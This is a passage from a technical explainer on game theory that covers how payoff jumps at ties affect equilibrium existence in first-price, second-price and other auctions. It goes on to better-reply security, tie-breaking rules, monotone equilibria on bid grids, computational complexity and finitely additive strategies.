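If v is greater than r, the graph of this utility is zero for bids below r, jumps to v − r as the bid passes r, and then falls with slope −1, because every extra dollar bid is an extra dollar paid. The payoff from a tie is a single point halfway up the jump.

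With v = 2 and r = 1, a bid of 1 gives an average payoff of 0.5. A bid of 1.1 gives 0.9, 1.01 gives 0.99, and 1.001 gives 0.999. The best bid would be the smallest number greater than 1, but no such number exists, so the best-reply set is empty. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires best-reply sets to be nonempty.

The bids that yield at least 0.6 are those above 1 and up to 1.4. This set leaves out its boundary point at 1, where the payoff is only 0.5, so it isn't closed. The set is still convex and the payoff is still quasiconcave, so convexity is not the problem, unlike in the case of Lex and Vincent.

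In a second-price auction, the graph also jumps at r but is flat beyond r, and bidding one's true value is still a best reply. Reny points out that such jumps prevent us from applying Nash's theorem or Glicksberg's to either kind of auction.

### Two bidders who know each other's values

An auction can have an equilibrium even if one particular bid has no best reply. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2011) uses a first-price auction in which Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 2, and both know this.

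If a coin toss decides ties, there is no pure equilibrium. If the bids differ, the winner can bid slightly less and still win. If both bid the same amount below 2, Bob can bid slightly more and win every time instead of half the time. If both bid 2 or more, Alice wins half the time at a loss and would rather bid 0.

If Bob wins all ties, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 1. Bob wins and gains 1, and he would lose the item if he bid any less. Alice could win only by bidding more than her value. It is also an equilibrium for both to bid the same amount anywhere from 1 to 2, and these are exactly the prices that would clear the market if Alice and Bob were price-takers.

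A mixed equilibrium exists even with the coin toss. Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, shows this for an equivalent game in which two firms with different costs set prices and customers buy from the firm with the lower price. In equilibrium, the low-cost firm charges a price equal to its rival's cost, and the rival randomises over slightly higher prices. Textbooks often change the tie-breaking rule or allow only a finite set of prices, and some assert that the game has no solution without such a change.

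In the auction, Bob can bid 1 while Alice draws her bid uniformly from the interval between 0.5 and 1. Bob wins with probability 1, because Alice has zero probability of bidding exactly 1, and he gains 1. If he bid 0.9 instead, he would win only 80% of the time and gain 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 on average. Alice always loses, but she can't do better, because she would have to bid at least 1 to have any chance of winning.

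The mixed equilibrium has another advantage over the pure one, which requires Alice to bid 1. That bid is weakly dominated, because it can never earn her anything and a lower bid might. In the mixed equilibrium, she almost surely bids less than 1. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proves that under mild assumptions, every equilibrium of the pricing game in which no one plays a dominated strategy has the same outcome as Blume's.

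Making money indivisible can also restore a pure equilibrium, because there is then a smallest bid above the rival's. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *On the Complete Information First-Price Auction and its Intuitive Solution*, give an example in which the bidders have values of 90 and 100, a coin toss settles ties, and bids must be odd whole numbers. In the only equilibrium without dominated bids, they bid 89 and 91 respectively. But if the permitted bids are 1, 51, 76, 89, 91, 99 and so on, both bidding 1 is also an equilibrium. The bidder with value 100 then expects to gain 49.5, while bidding 51 would win for certain but yield only 49.

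Hassidim and colleagues also study markets where several items are sold at the same time, each in its own first-price auction. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists under some tie-breaking rule exactly when the market has clearing prices. The market with three buyers who each want a different pair of fruits has no clearing prices, so it has no pure equilibrium, however the auctioneer breaks ties.

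The buyers do have a mixed equilibrium. If a pair is worth 3, each buyer draws a number uniformly from [0, 1.5] and bids it on both fruits they want. Against these rivals, bids of x and y on the two fruits win both with probability 4xy/9, and the expected payment is 2(x² + y²)/3. The expected payoff is therefore −2(x − y)²/3, so equal bids break even and unequal bids lose money. The highest bidder gets their pair, and the second-highest pays for one fruit that is useless on its own.

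### Why private information often hides the jump

Bidders usually don't know exactly what their rivals will bid. Suppose a rival's bid has a continuous distribution G, where G(b) is the probability that it is at most b. A first-price bidder's expected payoff is then

(v − b)G(b).

The payoff jumps at a different point for each possible rival bid, and no single rival bid has positive probability, so the expected payoff is continuous. This is why the jumps caused no problem in the calculation for the earlier auction with values between 1 and 3.

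The jump returns if the rival's distribution has an atom, which is a single bid with positive probability. Suppose the rival bids exactly 1.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws a bid uniformly from [1, 2]. A bidder with value 2 then expects

- almost 0.15 from bidding just under 1.5;
- 0.25 from bidding 1.5;
- almost 0.35 from bidding just over 1.5.

The expected payoff falls again as the bid rises above 1.5, so there is no best reply. In general, an atom with probability q at a bid of r causes a jump of q(v − r).

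Atoms in bids can come from atoms in values. Kaplan and Zamir (2014), in *Advances in Auctions*, mention a first-price auction in which each of two bidders values the item at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only equilibrium is mixed. A bidder with value 0 bids 0, so the payoff of a bidder with value 1 jumps from 1/4 at a bid of 0 to about 1/2 just above it. The bidder with value 1 draws a random bid between 0 and 1/2, which is at most b with probability b/(1 − b). The payoff from any positive bid b in this range is

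(1 − b) × (1/2 + 1/2 × b/(1 − b)) = 1/2,

so the bidder is willing to randomise.

But atoms in bids can also occur when values are continuous, because a strategy may assign the same bid to many values. Reny gives an example with values uniform on [1, 3]. Both bidders bid 1 − 1/n if their value is at most 2, and 1 if it is higher. Before learning their value, each expects a payoff of

0.625 + 1/(8n).

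As n grows, these strategies converge to bidding 1 regardless of value. If both bidders do this, each wins half the time and gains 1 on average when they win, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. Both payoffs drop by 0.125 in the limit, even though the bids change by less and less. This happens because a bidder whose value is above 2 always beats one whose value is below 2 for every finite n, but in the limit they tie and a coin toss decides.

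Nobody would bid like this in equilibrium, since a bidder with a high value could gain by bidding slightly more than 1. But we don't know in advance which strategies form an equilibrium, and Kakutani's and Glicksberg's theorems require their conditions to hold for all strategies, including those that produce ties with positive probability.

*On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) notes that when values and bids are continuous, the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the usual symmetric equilibrium, because ties have probability zero. An unusual rule can still create other equilibria. For example, if nobody gets the item after a tie, everyone making the highest permitted bid is an equilibrium. If every tied bidder gets an item, everyone bidding zero is an equilibrium.

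Jackson and Swinkels (2005) prove in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions* that equilibria exist in a wide class of auctions with private values, and that the set of equilibria is the same under any tie-breaking rule. The jump in payoffs at ties makes existence harder to prove in these auctions, but it does not prevent an equilibrium from existing.

### When beating a rival is bad news

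Randomising doesn't always produce an equilibrium in a game with jumps. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) describes a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 1, and the largest number strictly below 1 wins. With two players, at least one wins no more than half the time. That player could win almost every time by naming a number close enough to 1, so no pair of strategies, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium.

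Ties can cause a similar problem in auctions with interdependent values, where a bidder's value depends on information that other bidders have, such as whether a painting is a forgery. With private values, a bidder whose value is above the tied bid wants to win every tie, and can do so by bidding slightly more. With interdependent values, a bidder may want to win a tie against a rival with one kind of information and lose it against a rival with another. If both kinds of rival make the same bid, no bid can beat one and lose to the other.

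Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002), in *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information*, give an example with a first-price auction and two bidders. Each bidder i sees a private signal tᵢ, drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and values the item at

5 + tᵢ − 4tⱼ,

where tⱼ is the rival's signal. A bidder with a signal of 0.5 thus values the item at 5.5 if the rival's signal is 0, but only at 1.5 if it is 1. Higher signals make a bidder more eager to win, but also make beating that bidder less attractive.

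The 2002 paper claimed that this auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores the bidders' signals. Andreas Blume found a counterexample, in which bidder 1 wins all ties:

- Bidder 2 always bids 3.5.
- Bidder 1 bids 3.5 if t₁ is at least 0.5, and 3.5 − εt₁ otherwise, for some small ε.

Bidder 2's bid reveals nothing, so the item is worth 3 + t₁ on average to bidder 1, who wants it at 3.5 only if t₁ is at least 0.5. Bidder 2 therefore wins only when t₁ is below 0.5, and in those cases the item is worth 4 + t₂ on average to bidder 2. By bidding slightly more, bidder 2 would win every time, but the item's average value would fall to 3 + t₂, so the higher bid would be less profitable.

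In *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2004) accept the correction. They say the original auction still has no equilibrium if both bidders have some chance of winning a tie, as with a coin toss, and they modify the auction to restore the broader claim.

In Blume's equilibrium, bidder 1 always loses when t₁ is below 0.5, so it costs nothing to bid less as the signal rises. The modified auction gives every bidder a reason to bid more when their signal is higher. With a small probability, below 1/200, there are two items instead of one. The auctioneer then draws a number uniformly from [0, 6] and gives a free item to each bidder whose bid exceeds it. A higher bid now always increases the chance of getting an item, so if any equilibrium exists, there is one in which bids never fall as signals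 rise. The proof shows that this is impossible:

1. **Both bidders have the same lowest bid, L.** If one bidder's lowest bid were below the other's, raising it slightly would cost nothing when there is one item and would help when there are two.
2. **L is below 4.75.** Even if the bidder with the higher signal always won, the item would be worth only 5 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 4⅓ to them on average. With a lowest bid of 4.75 or more, someone would lose money on average and would do better by bidding 0.
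3. **Both bid L with positive probability.** Suppose bidder 2 did not. Bidder 1 would then almost never win when t₁ is near 0. By bidding a little more, but still less than 4.75, bidder 1 could beat only rivals with signals below 1/32. Against them, the item is worth at least 5 − 4/32 = 4.875, so the higher bid is profitable.
4. **The two bidders cannot share the ties at L.** Some range of signals leads bidder 1 to bid L. At the lower of two such signals, the item must be worth at least L on average when bidder 1 wins a tie, or bidder 1 would bid less to avoid winning. At the higher signal, it is worth strictly more than L, so bidder 1 would bid slightly more and win every tie.
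5. **One bidder cannot win all the ties either.** Suppose bidder 1 does. Bidder 2 must then bid L at every signal, because lowering a higher bid towards L would save money and lose only wins that aren't worth their price. The item is therefore worth 3 + t₁ on average to bidder 1, who is willing to win at L when t₁ is near 0 only if L is at most 3. But by bidding slightly more than L, bidder 2 could beat every rival who bids L and get an item worth at least 3 + t₂ on average.

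Steps 4 and 5 cover every tie-breaking rule that ignores signals. The 2002 paper shows that an equilibrium exists if bidders can also report their private information to settle ties. The next section explains this result.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows their own value has a simple best strategy, but a bidder who is unsure of it may not. *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* (Jackson, 2005) studies bidders whose value is a weighted average of a private part, which they know, and a common part, which is the same for everyone. Each bidder's signal usually reveals the common part but is occasionally uninformative. The auction breaks ties at random.

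A degenerate equilibrium always exists, in which one bidder bids at least the item's highest possible value and everyone else bids zero. Jackson excludes it by requiring equilibria either to be symmetric or to avoid both dominated strategies and bids that are not limits of undominated ones. Equilibria of both kinds exist when only the private part of the value matters or only the common part does. If both parts matter, however little weight one of them has, neither kind exists when uninformative signals are rare enough and the possible private values are close enough together.

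*Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games* (Jackson and Swinkels, 1999) presents a simpler version with two bidders. The private part is worth $0 or $1 and the common part $0 or $4, each with equal probability, and a bidder has a 5% chance of getting an uninformative signal. Bidders with informative signals know what the item is worth to them and bid that amount, which is $0, $1, $4 or $5.

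The item is worth either $0 or $4 to an unsure bidder whose private part is worth nothing, so any bid above $4 is dominated. A bid from $1 to $4 beats or ties with an informed rival who bids $1. That rival bids $1 only when the common part is worthless, so an unsure bidder who won would pay $1 for an item worth nothing to them. Such rivals appear almost a quarter of the time. The unsure bidder can gain only against rivals who are also unsure, and these are too rare to make up for the loss, even if a bid of exactly $1 wins only half of its ties. The unsure bidder must therefore bid less than $1.

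An unsure bidder who bids below $1 pays a positive price only when they beat another unsure bidder with no private value. The item is then worth $2 on average, more than any price below $1. Both bidders want to win for certain in this case, but they can't both, and whoever doesn't can gain by bidding closer to $1. As in the game of naming numbers, there is no largest bid below $1, and mixed strategies don't help.

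If the auction accepts only bids in whole cents, the unsure bidder can bid 99 cents. As the smallest unit of money shrinks, this bid approaches $1, where it ties with the informed rivals' bids, which the unsure bidder wanted to lose to. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the unsure bidder then wins a worthless item half the time. Jackson and Swinkels therefore warn that equilibria of auctions with finer and finer bid increments need not converge to an equilibrium of the continuous auction. They add that with three bidders, the example has no sensible equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores private information.

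Jackson extends the result to English auctions, in which bidders openly raise the price, but says it is unclear whether it holds for first-price auctions. It is also unclear whether continuous distributions of private information would restore equilibrium. Such distributions can make ties irrelevant when values are private, but ties are harder to rule out when values are interdependent, because a rival may bid high for purely private reasons, and a bidder may not want to win against that rival.

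## Existence proofs that tolerate jumps in payoffs

Most of the auctions in the last section have an equilibrium, but the jumps in payoffs break the standard proof that one exists. That proof requires every player to have a best reply to everything the others might do, while newer proofs require only better replies.

Reny describes the argument that nearly all of these proofs share. It starts by assuming that a game has no equilibrium. At every strategy profile, some player then has a better reply, meaning a strategy that does strictly better than their current one but need not be the best available. Better replies exist even where best replies don't, as in a first-price auction against a known rival bid. The proof joins these better replies into a correspondence that satisfies the conditions of a fixed-point theorem. The theorem gives a profile that belongs to its own set of better replies,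 so some player's strategy would have to be strictly better than itself. This is impossible, so the game has an equilibrium.

The difficulty is joining the better replies together. A reply that works against one profile may fail if the rivals change their strategies slightly, so each theorem needs a condition that rules this out.

### Security against small changes

A player can secure a payoff of α at a profile x if some strategy gives them at least α against the others' strategies in x and against all strategies close enough to those. A game is payoff secure if, at every profile, each player can secure their current payoff minus any positive amount, however small.

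Bertrand competition, in which two firms compete on price, has this property. Suppose the firms have no costs and their customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, or half a unit from each if the prices are equal. If both charge $1, each earns 50 cents. A firm that stays at $1 doesn't secure those 50 cents, because it earns nothing if its rival moves to 99.9 cents. But a firm that cuts its price to 99 cents earns 99 cents as long as its rival charges more than that.

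Payoff security alone doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose a single player names a number from 0 to 1 and receives that amount, except that naming 1 earns nothing. The game is payoff secure because there are no rivals whose moves could lower the player's payoff, but it has no equilibrium because there is no best number to name.

The missing condition is reciprocal upper semicontinuity, which Leo Simon introduced in 1987 under another name. It requires that when a sequence of strategy profiles and the payoffs along it both converge, if one player's payoff drops at the limit, another player's must jump up. In the pricing game, suppose the first firm's price rises toward $1 while the second firm charges exactly $1. Their payoffs approach $1 and zero. When the prices meet, the first firm's payoff drops to 50 cents and the second's rises to 50 cents, because the customers who leave the first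 firm go to the second.

Reny proved in 1999 that the two conditions together guarantee a pure equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is bounded and quasiconcave in that player's own strategy. In the pricing game's equilibrium, both firms charge zero, which is their cost.

The first-price auction with values uniform on [1, 3] fails the second condition. In the sequence from the last section, both bidders' expected payoffs approach 0.625 but drop to 0.5 at the limit, where both bid 1.

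Reny's more general condition, better-reply security, covers this case. Let x be a profile that is not an equilibrium, and let the vector α be the limit of the players' payoffs along some sequence of profiles converging to x. The condition requires that, for every such x and α, some player i can secure more than αᵢ at x.

In the auction, someone must therefore be able to secure more than 0.625 when everybody bids 1. Suppose bidder 1 always bids 9/8, whatever their value. If bidder 2's strategy is close to always bidding 1, then bidder 2 bids less than 9/8 with probability at least 6/7. Bidder 1's value is 2 on average, so bidder 1 expects at least

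6/7 × (2 − 9/8) = 3/4.

This exceeds 0.625, so bidder 1 gains by deviating from every profile near the end of the sequence.

Which player deviates may depend on α. In the pricing game, suppose firm 1 charges 99.9 cents and firm 2 charges $1. Firm 2 would gain by cutting its price to 99 cents, but firm 1 already has all the customers and would earn less if it did the same. If firm 2 has the lower price, the roles are reversed. A condition that required one player to improve on every nearby profile with a single strategy would exclude the pricing game.

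Better-reply security also correctly excludes the game in which the largest number strictly below 1 wins. Suppose player 1 names 1 − 1/n and player 2 names 1 − 1/(2n). Player 2 wins for every n, so if winning is worth 1, the payoffs are 0 and 1. In the limit both players name 1 and nobody wins, and this is not an equilibrium. Player 2 cannot secure more than 1, and player 1 cannot secure more than 0 because the rival can always name a number between player 1's number and 1.

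### Theorems for mixed strategies

When players may randomise, there is a short proof that uses only Nash's theorem for finite games. Reny's version goes as follows:

1. Suppose the game has no mixed equilibrium. The condition then gives each profile of mixed strategies a neighbourhood and a finite list of strategies, such that at every profile in the neighbourhood some player gains by switching to a strategy on the list.
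2. The set of mixed profiles is compact, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Combining their lists gives one finite list that contains a profitable deviation from every profile.
3. Now let the players use only the strategies on this list. By Nash's theorem, this finite game has an equilibrium.
4. That equilibrium is also a profile of the original game, and no strategy on the list is a profitable deviation from it. This contradicts step 2.

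If a game with mixed strategies is better-reply secure, it satisfies the condition in step 1. Reny showed in 1999 that a large class of first-price auctions has this property. These auctions therefore have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, although the theorem doesn't rule out random bids.

An earlier theorem, published by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin in 1986, shows why randomising helps. A player can replace each price or bid with a random one from a small interval around it. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's assumptions, this lowers the player's payoff only slightly, and exact ties then have probability zero, so the player's expected payoff varies continuously with what the rivals do. Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that the sum of the players' payoffs never drops at a limit. Bertrand competition satisfies this because the customers at a tie pay the same total as before.

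If a coin toss decides ties, the auction in which Alice values the item at 1 and Bob at 2 doesn't satisfy this condition, because Alice may win the tie. It isn't better-reply secure either. Suppose Alice bids 1 − 1/n and Bob bids 1, for payoffs of 0 and 1. As n grows, the bids meet at 1, where Bob gets only 0.5. He can recover almost all of his loss by bidding slightly more, but better-reply security requires that Bob can secure more than 1 or Alice more than 0, and neither can. This auction still has a mixed equilibrium, as the last section showed, so better-reply security is sufficient for existence but not necessary.

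### Tie-breaking as part of the solution

The same auction has a simple pure equilibrium if Bob wins all ties. In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame proposed solving for the tie-breaking rule along with the strategies. For example, when two shops charge the same price, customers don't care where they buy, and the theory doesn't require them to divide equally.

Simon and Zame assign each strategy profile a set of possible payoff lists instead of a single list. The set has one member except at a tie, where it contains the payoffs from every way of dividing the item or the customers, including every lottery. They prove that if these sets are nonempty and convex and their graph is compact, then some choice of one list from each set produces a game with a mixed equilibrium.

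Equilibria on finer and finer bid grids indicate which tie-breaking rule to choose. If Alice and Bob must bid in whole cents and a coin toss decides ties, Alice bidding 99 cents and Bob bidding $1 is an equilibrium. As the grid becomes finer, both bids approach $1, and Bob wins every time. In the limit the bids tie, so the tie-breaking rule must favour Bob to preserve the outcome. The sets must be convex because the two bidders might instead win in varying proportions along the sequence, and the limit is then an average.

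With private information, bids from people who know different things can also become equal in the limit, as happened with the unsure bidder's 99 cents in the last section. A tie-breaking rule can then recreate the outcome on the grid only if it depends on what the bidders know, so the auctioneer has to ask them.

Jackson and colleagues prove in their 2002 paper that equilibrium existence is restored if bidders report their private information and the auctioneer uses the reports only to settle ties. With some tie-breaking rule, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports truthfully. Jackson and Swinkels explain in their 1999 draft why bidders don't gain by lying. Whatever a bidder could gain by lying in a tie, they could almost have gained if bids were restricted to a fine grid, by bidding like the type they pretend to be, and that is unprofitable in the grid equilibrium.

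One of their examples, originally from Eric Maskin and John Riley, is a first-price auction with two bidders. Each bidder has a signal of 0 with probability 2/3 or 1 with probability 1/3, and values the item at

3 + (own signal) − 2 × (rival's signal).

Maskin and Riley argued that this auction has no equilibrium, even if tied bidders then hold a second-price auction among themselves. If everyone bids 2.5, winning yields an average of 7/3 − 2.5 (a loss) with a low signal and 10/3 − 2.5 (a gain) with a high signal. If a coin toss decided ties, bidders with low signals would bid less and those with high signals would bid more.

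Suppose instead that the tied bidders report their signals, that a high report beats a low one, and that a coin toss decides between equal reports. The expected payoffs are now:

| | Low signal | High signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 2.5 and report truthfully | 1/6 | 11/12 |
| Bid 2.5 and lie | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Bid slightly more than 2.5 | about −1/6 | about 5/6 |
| Bid less than 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Truthful reporting is best for both types, so this is an equilibrium. A low-signal bidder who lied would win more often against low-signal rivals, when the item is worth 3, but would also sometimes beat a high-signal rival and pay 2.5 for an item worth 1.

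The general theorem for infinitely many types assumes that payoffs are linear in the probabilities of winning, as expected payoffs in auctions are. Jackson and Swinkels warn that the tie-breaking rule may be very complicated and that designing it may require detailed knowledge of the bidders' information. Real auctions also announce their tie-breaking rule in advance, and Jackson and Swinkels report Reny's 1999 objection that an auction model cannot let the solution determine some of the payoffs. For auctions with private values, they answer that the special rule is never used.

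### Why the rule doesn't matter with private values

Suppose the bidders' values have no atoms and are not too closely dependent. Perfectly correlated values, for example, are excluded. Jackson and Swinkels start with an equilibrium of the auction with reports and show that it is also an equilibrium with a coin toss. For a first-price auction of one item, the argument is:

1. **A tied bidder wants to win or wants to lose.** With private values, a bidder whose value is above the tied bid of b wants to win however the rivals came to bid b, and one whose value is below b wants to lose. Only a bidder with a value of exactly b is indifferent, and this has probability zero.
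2. **Each tied bidder must already get what they want.** Otherwise they could bid slightly more to win for certain or slightly less to lose for certain.
3. **Ties therefore have probability zero.** Nobody bids more than their value, so almost every bidder in a tie at b wants to win for certain. At most one of them can.
4. **A coin toss can replace the special rule.** The equilibrium payoffs stay the same, because ties almost never occur. A deviating bidder might still aim at a bid that a rival makes with positive probability. But moving that bid slightly up or down avoids the tie and does almost as well, so if the deviation were profitable now, a nearby one would have been profitable under the original rule.

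Step 1 is false when values are interdependent, as in the example with signals of 0 and 1.

Step 3 requires ruling out bids above value. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [2, 3] and the other's on [4, 5]. If the second bidder wins ties, there is an equilibrium in which both always bid 4 and therefore always tie. But the first bidder's bid of 4 is weakly dominated, because it could win only at a loss. Jackson and Swinkels exclude such equilibria by considering only limits of equilibria in which bidders make every bid on a grid with some small probability.

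The published theorem (Jackson and Swinkels, 2005) covers auctions of several units, reserve prices, entry costs and correlated values. It also covers double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids. Double auctions always have a useless equilibrium in which sellers ask too much, buyers offer nothing and no one trades. The 1999 draft adds a fictitious trader who occasionally makes random offers. Some buyers and sellers then bid seriously in the hope of meeting this trader, which gives others a reason to bid seriously too. Jackson and Swinkels show that some trade remains as the fictitious trader's activity shrinks to zero.

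### Bid grids and increasing strategies

The theorems so far allow implausible strategies, such as random bids or bids that fall as values rise. Athey (2001) began another line of work, on equilibria in which each bidder makes a definite bid that never falls as their value rises.

The method starts with a finite grid of bids. An increasing strategy is then a step function, described by a short list of cutoffs. For example, suppose two bidders have values uniform on [1, 3] and may bid only 1, 1.5 or 2, with a coin toss for ties. A strategy consists of two cutoffs, the values at which the bidder switches from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, the first cutoff is 5/3 and the second is 3, so nobody bids 2. A bidder with a value of 5/3 wins with probability 1/6 by bidding 1 and with probability 2/3 by bidding 1.5, and expects to gain 1/9 either way.

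Possible lists of cutoffs form a compact convex set. A small change in a rival's cutoffs changes the probability of each rival bid only slightly, so payoffs are continuous even though ties are common. Kakutani's theorem also requires best replies to form a convex set, which follows from a single-crossing condition. The condition is that a bidder who prefers a higher bid to a lower one at some value still prefers it at any higher value, provided the rivals use increasing strategies. Athey proves that every game with finitely many actions that satisfies this condition has a pure equilibrium.

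The last step makes the grid finer and takes a limit. In the grid with three bids, the bidders tie with probability 5/9, whereas in the continuous auction they bid (v + 1)/2 and never tie. In general, the limit is an equilibrium if the probability of a tie for the highest bid goes to zero, which it did not in the second-price auction with unsure bidders. Athey proves that the limit is an equilibrium for first-price auctions with different kinds of bidders and reserve prices, and Reny and Shmuel Zamir's 2004 paper carefully analyzes ties in such auctions.

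This approach restricts how values can be related. A standard assumption is affiliation, which roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. In an example from Jackson and Swinkels that violates affiliation, two non-negative values are uniformly distributed over all pairs that add up to less than 12. A bidder with a value of 11.99 knows that the rival's value is below 0.01, so need not bid more than about a cent. If bids never fell as values rose, bidders with lower values would also have to bid almost nothing, which cannot be an equilibrium. The auction has an equilibrium by Jackson and Swinkels's theorem, but not one in increasing strategies.

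Increasing strategies can also be unreasonable. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, consider a first-price auction in which one bidder's value is uniform on [0, 5], the other's is uniform on [7, 8], and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 8. In one equilibrium, the first bidder always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. Both strategies are weakly increasing, since neither bid falls as the bidder's value rises, but bidding 5 is dominated for the first bidder.

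He and colleagues show that the usual conditions don't guarantee an increasing equilibrium without dominated actions. In their counterexample, each action has two components. One player has only two undominated actions, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither is higher than the other. An increasing strategy without dominated actions must therefore use the same one for every type, and the players' best replies then cycle.

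He and colleagues define a perfect monotone equilibrium as one in increasing strategies that remain best replies when rivals make small random mistakes. They prove that it exists if payoffs meet two stronger conditions. The gain from a higher action must grow with the player's type, whereas single crossing only prevents the gain from turning into a loss. The components of an action must also complement each other, which they always do when the action is a single bid.

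These results assume continuous payoffs, so auctions need a separate proof. The proof adds a small probability of random bids, finds an increasing equilibrium on a grid, makes the grid finer, and only then reduces the probability of random bids to zero. It shows that first-price auctions with affiliated private values have perfect monotone equilibria. For interdependent values, He and colleagues assume that whether winning at a given bid is profitable depends only on the bidder's own information. This excludes auctions in which a bidder who beats a rival should lower their estimate of the item's value.

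### Computing equilibria on a bid grid

An equilibrium that exists on a grid may still be hard to compute. Aris Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study bidders with continuous values and a finite set of bids in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021). They show that finding an approximate pure equilibrium is PPAD-complete if bidders may disagree about how each other's values are distributed.

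When bidders agree on the distributions, the difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on the tie-breaking rule. In *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, Xi Chen and Binghui Peng (2023) show that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the rule is part of the input, even if it specifies only who wins ties among two or three bidders and breaks all other ties uniformly at random. If all ties are broken uniformly at random, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy.

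A rule that names the winner of each tie can make a bidder's payoff depend on a few particular rivals, much as a gate in a circuit depends on its inputs. Breaking ties with equal probability treats all rivals alike, which makes it harder to construct a computationally hard problem. This is consistent with Jackson and Swinkels's finding that the tie-breaking rule is irrelevant, because their bidders can always avoid a tie by bidding slightly more or less. When bids are restricted to a grid, bidders can't make such small adjustments, and ties have positive probability.

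### Finitely additive strategies

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, impose no conditions on jumps. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has a mixed equilibrium, whatever the players' action sets, if "mixed" is defined more broadly than usual.

Ordinary probabilities are countably additive: for any infinite sequence of sets that don't overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires only that

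p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B)

for two sets that don't overlap, and hence for any finite number of them. This allows a strategy of bidding "just above $1". It gives probability 1 to the bids between $1 and $1 + δ for every positive δ, however small, and probability zero to every individual bid. Now divide the bids above $1 and up to $2 into those above $1.50, those from there down to $1.25, those from there down to $1.125, and so on. Each piece has probability zero, but all the pieces together have probability 1, which countable additivity forbids.

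A bidder with a value of $2 who bids just above a known rival bid of $1 wins for certain, expects to pay exactly $1 and gains $1. This is the best reply that was missing in the last section. The theorem also applies to auctions with private information if we treat a bidder's whole plan of bids as a single action.

A harder test is a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, which has no equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies, even approximately. Player 1 names a number x and player 2 a number y, both from 0 to 1:

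- Player 2 wins $1 from player 1 if y is greater than x by less than 1/2.
- They draw if y = x or y = x + 1/2.
- Otherwise player 1 wins $1 from player 2.

Player 1 wins at least 1/3 of a dollar on average by naming 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. Player 2 can limit the average loss to 3/7 of a dollar by naming 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither can guarantee anything better with an ordinary mixed strategy, because player 2 can hold the loss to 1/3 against any such strategy of player 1, and player 1 can win at least 3/7 against any such strategy of player 2. The difference is 2/21, so at any pair of these strategies, at least one player can gain 1/21 of a dollar or more by deviating.

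The gap comes from numbers slightly below 1/2, where each player wants to be closer to 1/2 than the other. A finitely additive strategy can put probability closer to 1/2 than any particular number below it. Suppose player 1 puts probability 2/7 on 0, 1/7 just below 1/2, and 4/7 on 1. Player 2 then loses at least 3/7 on average, whatever number they name. This strategy and player 2's mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 form an equilibrium.

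In another equilibrium, player 2 names just below 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, while player 1 names 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. Player 1 then wins only 1/3. When one player's gain is the other's loss, all ordinary equilibria give the same payoffs, so these two equilibria depart from the usual theory.

An obvious objection is that nobody can carry out a plan to name a number just below 1/2. If both players adopt such a plan, it is unclear who is closer to 1/2. For any fixed choice by one player, the other is closer with probability 1, so the expected payoff depends on whose choice one averages over first.

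Khan and colleagues reply that these strategies should be interpreted through finite approximations of the game. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium that is a limit of equilibria on finite sets of actions, and that such equilibria can also survive repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. They also show that the order of averaging creates no problems for these limits. When action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, finitely additive equilibria give the same payoffs as ordinary ones.

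In Sion and Wolfe's game, if both players choose from the same fine, evenly spaced grid that contains 1/2, player 1 wins 2/5 on average. Each player names the grid point just below 1/2 with probability 1/5 and names 1 with probability 3/5. With the remaining probability of 1/5, player 1 names 0 and player 2 names 1/2. If only player 1's grid has an extra point closer to 1/2, player 1 wins 3/7, and if only player 2's has one, player 1 wins 1/3. Who can get closer to 1/2 therefore affects the result however fine the grids are, but the continuous game doesn't specify this. Khan and colleagues argue that finitely additive strategies keep this information, which countably additive ones lose.

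The reply therefore gives the strategies a practical meaning, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. In an auction where everyone bids in whole cents, the shared grid is a natural choice. Where the rules don't suggest a grid, the modeller has to choose one, and the prediction may depend on that choice. A computer also cannot draw a bid from "just above $1", so calculating or simulating an equilibrium still requires an approximation with ordinary probabilities.

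## Smoothing the allocation rule to prove and compute equilibrium in budgeted ad auctions

When somebody scrolls through a news feed, auctions decide which adverts appear. Each showing of an advert is called an impression. An advertiser may enter millions of these auctions with a single budget for the whole day, so the auctions can't be analysed separately.

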